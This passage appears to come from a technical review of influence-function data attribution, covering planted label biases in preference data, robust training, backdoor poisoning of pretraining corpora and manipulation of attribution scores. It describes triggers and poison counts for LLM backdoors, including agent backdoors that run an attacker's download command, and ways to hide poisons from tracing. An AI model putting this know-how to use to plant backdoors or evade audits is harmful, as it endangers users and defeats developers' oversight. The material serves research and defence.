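Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used influence scores to look for two biases that they had planted in HH. Each experiment used 15,000 training pairs. For the length bias, they made the longer answer the preferred one in a fifth of the pairs, which reversed 6.56% of all the labels. For the sycophancy bias, two language models rated how sycophantic each answer was from 1 to 5. Min and colleagues reversed the label if the preferred answer was less sycophantic than the other by under 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of the labels.

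They built each validation set from held-out pairs that contradict the bias. The Concise set contains 2,629 pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer, and the Less Sycophantic set contains 171 in which they preferred the less flattering one. Training on a label that rewards length raises the loss on the Concise set, so a biased pair should have a negative influence. (Min and colleagues use the opposite sign.)

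The reward model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA. Min and colleagues computed influence with DataInf and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, the compression reduced the running time from about 29 hours to 11 with almost no change in accuracy.

The table compares influence with four other scores. Confidence is the probability that the reward model gives the recorded label, and entropy measures how evenly the model splits probability between the two answers. The last two scores measure how far a training pair's internal features are from those of the validation pairs.

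| Detector | Length, AUROC | Length, average precision | Flattery, AUROC | Flattery, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Confidence | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |

At the same rate of false alarms, influence also had higher recall than GPT-4o (by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for flattery) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (by 25.6% for length and 11.9% for flattery). Both language models had seen a few examples and judged only which answer was more helpful.

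Influence is clearly the best of these detectors, but to find 80% of the planted length errors, a reviewer would still have to check about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only one in seven of those would have a reversed label. For flattery, they would have to check more than half of the dataset.

The comparison also leaves out a simple detector for the length experiment, which is to flag every pair whose preferred answer is longer. This rule would find all the reversed labels, since they all favor the longer answer. Judging by the share of such pairs in the data, its AUROC would be roughly 0.65 to 0.7, better than the four baselines but worse than influence. Flattery has no equally simple rule, so the flattery result is better evidence that influence is useful, even though the score is lower.

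Min and colleagues also ranked pairs with their original labels. Four annotators, two of them from the research team, judged the 100 most harmful pairs without knowing the recorded labels. With the Concise set, the annotators disagreed with 47 of the 100 labels, compared with 13 of 100 for random pairs. With the Less Sycophantic set, they disagreed with 55, compared with 33 of 100 for random pairs from that sample.

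Reversing the labels of the most harmful pairs and retraining had mixed effects. In the length experiment, reversing 9.84% of the labels raised accuracy from 49.9% to 64.1% on the Concise set but lowered it from 44.9% to 38.1% on the Verbose set, where annotators had preferred the longer answer. Weighted by the size of each set, these figures imply that overall accuracy went from 47% to 49%, both no better than guessing. The model trained on the original labels also reached only 49%. The relabeling therefore shifted the model toward short answers without clearly making it more accurate overall. In the flattery experiment, overall accuracy on the two much smaller validation sets rose from 64% to 70%.

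### Guiding a non-expert labeler

Influence scores can also help a labeler change how they judge answers. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who labels 432 pairs, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218. Both judge answers using the same human ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but they weight the ratings differently. In that order, Alice's weights are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, while one version of Bob uses 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3.

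Suppose one answer is rated 2 points higher than another for correctness and 1 point lower for both complexity and verbosity. Alice's total for it is higher by 2.08 − 0.47 + 0.33 = 1.94, so she prefers it. Bob's total for it is lower by 3.9, so he prefers the other answer.

Min and colleagues trained a reward model on Bob's labels and computed how each of his pairs influenced the model's fit to Alice's labels. They treated the more harmful half of Bob's pairs as mislabeled, fitted a linear classifier to separate the two halves using the rating differences within each pair, and used the classifier's weights as Bob's new weights. Averaged over five versions of Bob, his agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 points from 73%, and the reward model's accuracy rose by 2.2 points. Replacing influence with Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbors made Bob's labeling worse.

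The result is promising where expert labels are scarce, because about 50 of Alice's pairs were enough. However, this was a simulation, so no person had to learn anything. It also assumed that experts and non-experts differ only in how much correctness matters to them, while real ones may also disagree about how correct an answer is.

### Pruning a preference dataset

A developer could remove harmful pairs instead of relabeling them. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tried this on TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries. To save computation, they kept about 8,500 pairs with short summaries and discarded the original posts. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with LoRA, averaged each training pair's influence over 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful pairs and retrained.

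Removing 10% of the pairs raised test accuracy by 1.5%, the largest gain observed. The gain was not statistically significant, because the test set had only 1,000 pairs. Removing 15% gave about the same accuracy as the full dataset. Pruning by gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, did no better than removing pairs at random.

Gradient similarity, however, was better at finding helpful pairs. Removing the 30% it ranked most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the influence function's top 30% reduced accuracy only to about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that the model learns something new from helpful pairs, and that these pairs lie in flat regions of the loss, where the Hessian makes little difference. Harmful pairs, they suggest, lie in steep directions, where the curvature helps distinguish surprising errors from ordinary noise.

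The two methods' rankings don't fit this explanation well. If the Hessian made little difference for helpful pairs, the methods should agree on which pairs are most helpful, but they agreed on these barely more than they would by chance. They agreed strongly on the most harmful pairs, where their results were supposed to differ. The test set is so small that the difference in results from pruning harmful pairs may be mostly noise. The difference for helpful pairs is larger and still needs an explanation.

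### Mistakes and honest disagreement

An annotator who prefers an answer because they misread it has made a mistake, and would probably change the label on a second look. But two annotators who disagree about whether a recipe should include background on each ingredient may want different things, without either being mistaken. Wu cites a study that found diverging preferences in over 30% of examples, mostly for systematic reasons, and reports that researchers agreed with the HH annotators only 63% of the time.

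An influence score cannot separate mistakes from disagreements, because it only measures whether a label pushes the model toward or away from the validation labels. In Min and colleagues' length experiment, the results depended heavily on the choice of validation set. With the Concise set, influence had an AUROC of 0.80 for detecting the planted labels. With the Verbose set it was 0.20, meaning that influence usually ranked the biased labels as more helpful than the others. Concise pairs from a dataset with different kinds of requests and answers gave only 0.62.

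The same choice can have side effects far from the intended target. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted 74,508 preference pairs to make a 9-billion-parameter reward model less biased toward long and heavily formatted answers. They computed an influence-like score by sampling many slightly different versions of the trained model. If versions with lower loss on a training pair also tend to have lower loss on a benchmark, giving that pair more weight should improve performance on the benchmark.

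The benchmark, RM-Bench, has an Easy part, where the correct answer is longer or more formatted than the wrong one, and a Hard part, where it is shorter or plainer. Wang and colleagues chose weights for the pairs that were intended to raise the loss on the Easy part and lower it on the Hard part. They swapped the labels of the pairs that received negative weights, about 5.3% of the total.

Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the Hard part and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the Easy part, while overall accuracy barely changed. The largest drop was on harmless requests that a model should answer, where accuracy on the Easy part fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which annotators had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. Those labels were reasonable, but they counted as evidence of length bias under the target. A second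 target, with separate goals for each type of request, raised accuracy on the Hard part by 10.2 points instead of 14.2, with a smaller loss on the Easy part.

Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that validation labels are an imperfect standard. They divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence on a validation set and continued DPO training on each third. Training on the lowest third worsened results on separate test pairs, as expected. Training on the highest third eventually raised the test loss too, apparently because the model overfitted to a narrow group of pairs. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. They attribute this to annotators' subjectivity, which makes the validation gradient an unreliable guide to people's general preferences.

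They therefore keep only pairs with middling scores. To avoid computing gradients, they approximate influence with the reward gap and with the difference in loss between the current model and one trained on the validation set. The approximation took 5 minutes instead of 10 hours for 5,000 pairs and a 1-billion-parameter model. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the selected 64% of a dataset raised its win rate against the model before DPO from 78% to 84%. Training only on the discarded pairs still gave a win rate of 64%, so many of those pairs probably had reasonable labels.

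### Training that discounts doubtful pairs

Robust training tries to limit the damage from wrong labels without a separate search for them. Robust DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, assumes that each label is flipped with a known probability ε and uses the loss

[(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss with the correct labels. It corrects the total loss without identifying which pairs were flipped, and it requires an estimate of ε.

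Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, infer which pairs are corrupted during training. Their method, R³M, adds a correction δ to each pair's reward gap and charges a penalty for using it:

loss = −log σ(Δ + δ) + λ|δ|

The best correction has a simple formula, δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − Δ, 0), so the method adds almost no computation. The correction limits each pair's weight in the gradient to at most λ. With λ = 0.1, the correction is 4.2 for the pair with a gap of −2, whose weight falls from 0.88 to 0.1, and zero for the pair with a gap of +3, whose weight stays at 0.05.

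R³M gives a positive correction to every pair whose recorded label has a probability below 1 − λ. It therefore flags the same pairs as a loss cutoff would, and the simplest detectors for ordinary class labels also use such a cutoff. Bukharin and colleagues prove that R³M can recover the true rewards if the number of corrupted pairs grows more slowly than the dataset.

"Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback" combined R³M with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and used Claude 3 to compare the trained model's answers with those it gave before DPO. R³M flagged 1.2% of the preference pairs in HH and 10.8% in a summarization dataset. Claude 3's preference matched the recorded label less often on the flagged pairs than on the others.

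| Method | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| Filter by reward gap, then DPO | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| R³M with DPO | 64.1% | 62.1% |

Filtering required training twice and made the dialogue model worse. R³M improved both models, so it is a good option when mistakes are isolated and there is no trusted validation set. It is less suited to a bias that many annotators share, because the reward model learns the bias too. The weak results for confidence in Min and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this.

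Newer methods try to handle errors that follow a pattern. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flip as dependent on the content of the pair, rather than assuming that errors are rare. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests a method called GAPO on labels flipped to favor shorter answers. GAPO was more accurate than other robust methods at every noise rate tested, although it doesn't explicitly model the noise. Robust training can therefore reduce the effect of some systematic biases, at least while enough of the remaining labels contradict them.

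## A few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus

A fine-tuning set often contains only thousands of examples, so a developer can usually compute a gradient for each one. A pretraining corpus can contain billions of documents, mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. The size of the corpus once seemed to offer some protection because, assuming an attacker needed to control a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%, each larger model would require more poisoned text.

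### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 language models from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears.

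They measured the attack's effect by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high for gibberish because its tokens are hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. The increase exceeded 200 for every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The main runs used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens.

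| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it did not need more poisoned documents. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

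One plausible reason is that clean documents rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to counteract the poisoned ones. In the earlier least-squares example, the trigger's weight likewise depended almost entirely on the examples that contained it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

The same pattern held for a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Ordinary evaluations would not have revealed the backdoor, since accuracy on seven standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point. In fine-tuning, too, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number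 of poisoned examples needed.

### Whether poisons reach the training data

Souly and colleagues put their poisons directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to publish them and hope they survived crawling and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that poisons in web page comments would survive. It simulates the comments in saved copies of pages instead of posting them on real sites.

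About 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to attempt roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus.

The estimate may be too high because it leaves out spam protection that isn't visible in a saved page, and because fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people comment without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. The estimate also depends on the filters of one open dataset, Dolma 3. Online advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, almost never appeared in the extracted text.

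Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. In one test, only 1.2% of documents poisoned with gibberish still contained it after rewriting, while 65% of documents claiming that one company's product was better than another's kept the claim. Rewriting would therefore probably remove most poisons of the kind that Souly and colleagues used, but not most of those that read like natural text.

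### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Fine-tuning after pretraining can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their Pythia models to answer German requests in English, the language-switching backdoor almost disappeared. They did not try this on the gibberish backdoor, so the result for 250 documents applies only to models at the end of pretraining.

Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training tokens to make models prefer certain companies over their competitors. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the poisoning raised the preference for the attacker's chosen company by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean conversations. Smaller models kept more of the effect.

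*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend with size. The researchers pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, using only clean data and methods including fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would download and run the attacker's program.

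One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could come up in normal use. The table gives the percentage of prompts with the trigger that produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path with company name | 13.1 | 51.9 | 92.7 |
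| Rare string | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |

These figures are for poisons written as ordinary prose, which worked much better than poisons written as sample conversations. A filter that looks for text resembling a chat transcript would therefore miss the more effective attack.

The two studies planted different behaviors and measured them differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Graf and colleagues averaged a preference over test questions, while the other study allowed 32 attempts, which makes a rare behavior easier to see.

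The attack by Hu and colleagues also used far more than a few hundred documents. Their smallest test used 2,500, or 0.0005% of the corpus, so 0.1% would be about 500,000. With 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the largest agent produced the command for 1.4% of prompts containing the string and for none of the same tasks without it. That result comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective file-path trigger at this level.

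### Why rarity makes detection hard

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned documents, and a detector flags all of them along with 0.1% of the clean ones. That makes about a million false positives, so the detector's precision is 250/1,000,250, or about 0.025%. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flagged document would need about eight years of full-time work.

| Clean documents wrongly flagged | False alarms | Precision |
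|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000,000 | 0.0025% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.025% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 4 million | 250 | 50% |

For comparison, SCR, one of the best image filters described earlier, wrongly flagged about 1% of clean images in its BadNets test.

Such a low rate of false alarms is also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 4 million, a researcher would need to run the detector on about 12 million clean documents without a false alarm. Tests with 10,000 examples, like many of those on fine-tuning data, are much too small. Even if the detector raised no false alarms on 10,000 clean documents, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 false alarms in a billion documents.

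Low precision matters less if the developer only wants to delete suspicious documents, because losing a million documents out of a billion would probably do little harm. The main difficulty is then recall. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents, a filter that removed 90% of them would leave 250, enough for the gibberish backdoor. To leave no more than 100, the filter would need a recall of at least 96%. Influence scores also require a trained model, so after deleting the documents, the developer would have to retrain or otherwise repair that model.

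### Scanning the corpus or starting from a triggered output

A developer who hasn't seen a symptom has to judge every document on its own. Self-influence is a poor guide because it tends to be low for poisons that support one another. Gibberish poisons may be an exception, because no model can predict random tokens and so the loss on these documents stays high. But the web contains a lot of other unpredictable text, such as serial numbers and garbled tables. Souly and colleagues similarly note that defenses that look for improbable tokens in a model's input can produce false alarms, because real data contains many anomalies.

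The search is much easier if the developer has a triggered output, because they can rank documents by their influence on that output or their similarity to it. Finding one poison near the top may be enough, because its text can reveal the trigger, and an ordinary text search can then find the other documents that contain it. For a reviewer who reads the top 100 documents to find a poison, fewer than 100 of the billion clean documents can rank above it. This is a demanding standard, but only one of the 250 poisons has to meet it.

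The follow-up search works best when the trigger is rare. A trigger such as a company's name in a file path also appears in many harmless documents, so the developer would have to search for the attacker's command as well. The whole approach depends on somebody having noticed the output.

### What it costs to score every document

Computing the gradient on a document takes about as much compute as training on it once. Scoring the whole corpus at one checkpoint therefore takes roughly as much compute as a single-pass pretraining run, and TracIn with ten checkpoints takes about ten times that. Comparing internal features takes about a third as much compute per document as computing gradients.

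Storing the gradients is a separate problem. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one gradient at two bytes per entry takes 26 gigabytes, so a billion of them would take 26 million terabytes. A developer can avoid storing them by scoring each document immediately and discarding its gradient, but then has to process the whole corpus again for every new set of queries. *Bergson* (2026) describes an open-source library that supports both methods.

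Compressing the gradients makes it practical to store them. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used random projection, multiplying each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. Dot products between the short lists are close to those between the full gradients. Their method, TrackStar, keeps 65,536 numbers per passage. They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training data, about 160 billion tokens. The index took up 87 terabytes, so a billion similar passages would need about 240 terabytes.

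TrackStar also divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size, gives less weight to directions that all the queries share, and scales the result to length 1. Chang and colleagues tested it on 5,415 factual prompts, such as one about which country a college is in. They compared it with Gecko, a model that compares texts by meaning, and BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

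The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of the first passage that states the fact, and how much the probability of the correct answer rises on average after one more training step on a top-ten passage.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| Gradient product | 0.003 | 0.04% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11% |

BM25 was best at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar found passages with a larger effect on the model. A crude poisoned document is likely to rank high with both methods, since it contains the trigger and causes the behavior. The plain gradient product failed, largely because it favored long, irrelevant passages with large gradients.

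Results from small tests may not hold for a full corpus. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 with 300 candidates per query, but fell to 0.001 with 19.6 million candidate sentences. A corpus of a billion documents would have about 50 times as many candidates.

Newer methods compress the gradients further. For each layer, the projected gradient is a table of numbers, which *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) can approximate as the product of one column and one row. A table with 256 rows and 256 columns then takes 512 numbers to store instead of 65,536. LoRIF uses part of this saving for larger tables, which give more accurate scores, and still needs up to 20 times less storage than LoGRA, an earlier projection method. In one test with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, LoGRA took 211 seconds, 96% of it loading gradients, while LoRIF took 7 seconds.

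*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Kim, 2026) reduces each stored number to a single bit. On fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters, this method was competitive with others that used over 100 times as much storage. These savings reduce the resources needed for repeated searches, but the developer still has to compute every gradient once.

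### Narrowing the search with text

Candidate retrieval avoids most of the gradient computation. A developer could use BM25 to select the 10,000 documents most similar to the triggered prompt and output, then compute gradients only for those. For a corpus of a billion documents, this reduces the number of gradients by a factor of 100,000. However, this method misses any poisoned document that BM25 doesn't select. BM25 should work well for a rare trigger because it gives rare words more weight.

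Exact text matching takes even less compute. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that searches the full training data of the OLMo models, several trillion tokens, for passages that appear word for word in a model's response. It takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response of 450 tokens. The search is fast because it uses a sorted index, so search time grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size.

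*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a similar tool, SimpleTrace, which finds the longest stretches of the response that occur in the corpus and estimates how rare each one is from the frequencies of its tokens. It keeps the rarest stretches, one for every 20 tokens of the response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. A response of 450 tokens would give at most 23 stretches and 230 documents.

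How well this works depends on the backdoor. If an agent issues a fixed malicious command, searching for that command should find the poisons that contain it. If the model produces random gibberish, the output probably matches nothing useful, and the developer would have to search for parts of the prompt instead. Small changes in wording also cause problems. In tests on code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke the matching text into short, common pieces, so OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first for longer snippets.

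Some poisons can't be found by searching the training data for text that matches the model's output. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained language models to give secret responses to secret prompts when neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the training data. Fewer than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned. Gradient-based attribution might still find such poisons, because it does not require them to resemble the output, but the experiment did not test this.

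### The largest searches so far

The table lists what appear to be the largest published searches of each kind as of 2026.

| Approach | Data searched | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching (OLMoTrace) | Several trillion tokens of training data | OLMo |
| Word and meaning search (BM25, Gecko) | 365 million passages, 160 billion tokens | None needed |
| Compressed gradients (TrackStar) | The same 365 million passages | 8 billion parameters |
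| Compressed gradients (LoRIF) | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | 70 billion parameters |

TrackStar's corpus was somewhat smaller than the 260 billion tokens Souly and colleagues used to train their largest model, so a gradient search at that scale looks feasible. But none of these searches was for planted poisons, and there appears to be no published test of whether attribution can find a few hundred poisoned documents in a full pretraining corpus.

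In July 2026, Mack, Tou and colleagues published a much smaller test in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. They fine-tuned language models with about 200 million parameters on pretraining text in which they had inserted "deploy" followed by "confidential" in 1,024 places. They then mixed 100 of the poisoned documents with 12,800 clean ones and tried to retrieve the poisoned ones. They report a poisoning rate of 0.078%, but these counts give about 0.78%.

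The queries were 120 ordinary documents with "deploy" inserted at a random position. For each query, Mack and colleagues ranked the 12,900 documents by how closely the model's internal features matched those for the query. They compared the raw features with two sparse versions, in which only a few features are active at a time. One version was built into the model, and the other came from a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder.

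All three found more poisons in the top 100 than for queries without the trigger, but Mack and colleagues describe the precision as low. The models produced the target word for at least 98% of test inputs with the trigger, so a weak backdoor can't explain the low precision. Part of the reason may be that each query consisted almost entirely of text unrelated to the trigger. The test did not include gradient-based scores or a plain text search for the two words. Poisons were about 31,000 times as common in this collection as 250 poisons would be among a billion documents.

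## Manipulating attribution to hide poisons or blame innocent data

In most tests so far, whoever planted the bad data ignored the scores a defender would compute, but real attackers may take them into account. If a company pays for training data according to its influence, sellers have a reason to raise their data's scores. Someone who plants poisons wants them to score low, or wants the defender to blame other people's data.

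These aims require different kinds of access. A seller or poisoner usually controls only a small part of the training data. Whoever trains the model also controls its parameters, which are used to compute every attribution score.

### Raising the score of one's own data

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies sellers who alter their data to earn more. In its scenario, a developer periodically retrains a model on the old data plus new contributions. For each validation example, the developer pays for the 100 training examples with the highest influence. The dishonest seller can't see the other training data, the validation set or the influence scores, and makes only small changes to real examples without changing their labels.

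Outliers tend to have high scores, and the seller can exploit this. An example's gradient grows with the prediction error 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Suppose the seller slightly changes an image of a "7" so that p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, although a person still sees a 7. The prediction error rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and in a two-class logistic regression the image's influence scores also grow about ninefold.

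The model will train on the altered image, which could shrink the error again. Wang and colleagues prove that this effect is small if the loss is strongly convex, because replacing one of n training examples changes the scores only by order 1/n. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, which can memorize a single image. The payment rule also favors the seller, who is paid wherever an example with a long gradient helps but isn't charged where it does harm.

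Data Shapley scores an example by its average effect when added to many subsets of the training data. One version of the manipulation needs only the previous model's predictions. The table shows the seller's share of all payments before and after the changes. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, the seller supplied 100 of 11,000 images.

| Data and model | Attribution method | Before | After | Ratio |
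|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Influence function | 0.98% | 6.31% | 6.4 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | TRAK | 1.12% | 6.68% | 6.0 |
| Digits, small network | Data Shapley | 1.12% | 2.18% | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.95% | 1.76% | 1.9 |
| Shakespeare, small language model | TRAK | 0.35% | 0.92% | 2.6 |

The study describes this as inflation of 185% to 643%, but those figures are the new share as a percentage of the old one, so the actual increase is 85% to about 544%. A second version assumes that the seller knows what kind of data the developer uses and how the developer trains the model, and can therefore train imitations of it. In the image tests, this version raised the seller's share to between 2.1 and 4.6 times the original.

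Random noise of the same strength barely changed the seller's share on MNIST, so the choice of changes clearly mattered there. On CIFAR-10, random noise raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25%, a gain more than a third as large as that from the deliberate changes. Noise alone may make these photographs more unusual, or the difference may come from random variation between training runs.

### Changing the model instead of the data

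Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, considered a dishonest trainer who can't change the training data or the test set. An auditor could detect invented influence scores, because genuine scores for many training and test examples form a table with a regular mathematical structure. The auditor can check for this structure by submitting test examples, and the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of input features.

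The trainer therefore delivers a different model with nearly the same accuracy, and anyone who calculates influence correctly on that model gets the scores the trainer wants. This can work because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, while influence depends on the exact probabilities and the curvature of the loss.

For example, suppose a logistic regression model predicts the recorded label for two training examples, with log-odds of 1 and 3. Its prediction errors are 0.27 and 0.047, so the first is about six times the second. Doubling all the model's weights doubles the log-odds but leaves every predicted class, and therefore accuracy, the same. The errors are now 0.12 and 0.0025, so the first is about 48 times the second, and the relative influence of the two examples has changed a lot.

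In the main experiment, the trainer tried to give one chosen training image the highest total influence on the test set. Yadav and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from a pretrained network and repeated the experiment for 50 randomly chosen images in each of three photo datasets.

| Dataset | Success, at most 3 points of accuracy lost | Success, no limit | Accuracy lost, no limit |
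|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

Giving the chosen image more weight during training never moved it to first place. One likely reason is that the model then fits the image more closely, which shrinks the image's gradient. Images that already had very high or very low scores were the easiest to move, because their scores were more sensitive to changes in the parameters.

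The manipulation was less reliable when the auditor used a test set that the trainer had not seen, especially for the very top ranks. Yadav and colleagues also prove that it is sometimes impossible, because for some combinations of training set, test set and chosen example, no logistic regression model puts the example near the top. Their experiments all used logistic regression and so don't show how easily a trainer could do the same with a deep network.

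A second experiment, on three tabular datasets about income, credit and criminal reoffending, showed how distorted scores can affect a later model. It used a published method that reweights the training data with influence scores, so that a new model gives favorable predictions to different groups at more similar rates. Multiplying the original model's weights by a constant left its predicted classes unchanged but distorted the scores. The gap between groups in the new model was then up to 16% larger than without the manipulation, at similar accuracy. The gap did not grow steadily with the size of the constant.

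### Participants in distributed training

In federated learning, participants keep their data and send only model updates, so an organizer who wants to reward them has to score each participant as a whole. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether a participant could raise its own score. It mainly used a Shapley score, which measures how much a participant's updates improve the shared model's performance, averaged over different groups of other participants.

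Ten participants each had about 3,000 images from only some of the classes. The dishonest participant was the one that scored lowest in honest training. It controlled only its own training and added a small number of artificial images from classes missing from its data. This can raise its score because the evaluation rewards a participant for filling gaps in what the model has learned.

In nine combinations of dataset and network, the participant rose from last place to between second and seventh. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its share of the total score rose from 5.5% to 16.8%. Most honest participants' shares fell, partly because all the shares add up to 100%. A few stayed the same or rose slightly, so the ranking among honest participants could change too.

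The study describes the shared model's accuracy as preserved, which is only roughly true. Accuracy fell in six of the nine combinations, by as much as 4.4 points, and rose in the other three, by as much as 7.1. Given these gains, part of the participant's higher score may have been deserved, even though the participant misrepresented where its contribution came from. The artificial images came from a generator trained on similar data, so they may have taught the shared model something useful about classes that the participant had no real images of.

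Participants who already ranked near the top gained little. Gao and colleagues also adapted the two methods from *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* to this setting. In one comparison, the adapted methods moved the last-ranked participant to sixth and eighth place, while the new method moved it to fourth. Altering individual examples probably works less well here because local training and averaging dilute the effect.

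The experiments included only one dishonest participant and tested only scores based on the shared model's performance, not the gradient-based scores that many tracing methods use.

### Hiding poisons from a trace

These studies show that influence scores can change without much change in accuracy, but most of the manipulations raise scores, whereas a poisoner wants low ones. An altered photograph earns its seller more because it has a high score, but someone tracing a wrong prediction to its source looks for training examples with high scores on that prediction. A larger prediction error also raises the photograph's self-influence, so the seller's changes could draw the attention of anyone looking for label errors.

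A poisoner might use high-scoring examples as decoys to push the real poisons down the ranking. The payment results suggest this would take many decoys. In the first MNIST test, the seller's 100 images filled an average of about six of the top 100 places for each validation example. However, that test measured influence on ordinary predictions, and decoys designed for one mistake might do better.

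A dishonest trainer has little need to hide poisons in the data, because they can plant a backdoor directly in the model. Manipulation by the trainer matters more when a company gives its model to outside auditors who use attribution to check where the model's behavior came from.

The usual poisoner controls only the poisons. Plain gradient products already give low scores to poisons that the model has learned well, so this attacker may not need to do anything special to avoid detection. GAS, which divides each gradient by its length, removes that advantage, so the attacker has to make the poisons' gradients point in a different direction from the target's to evade it.

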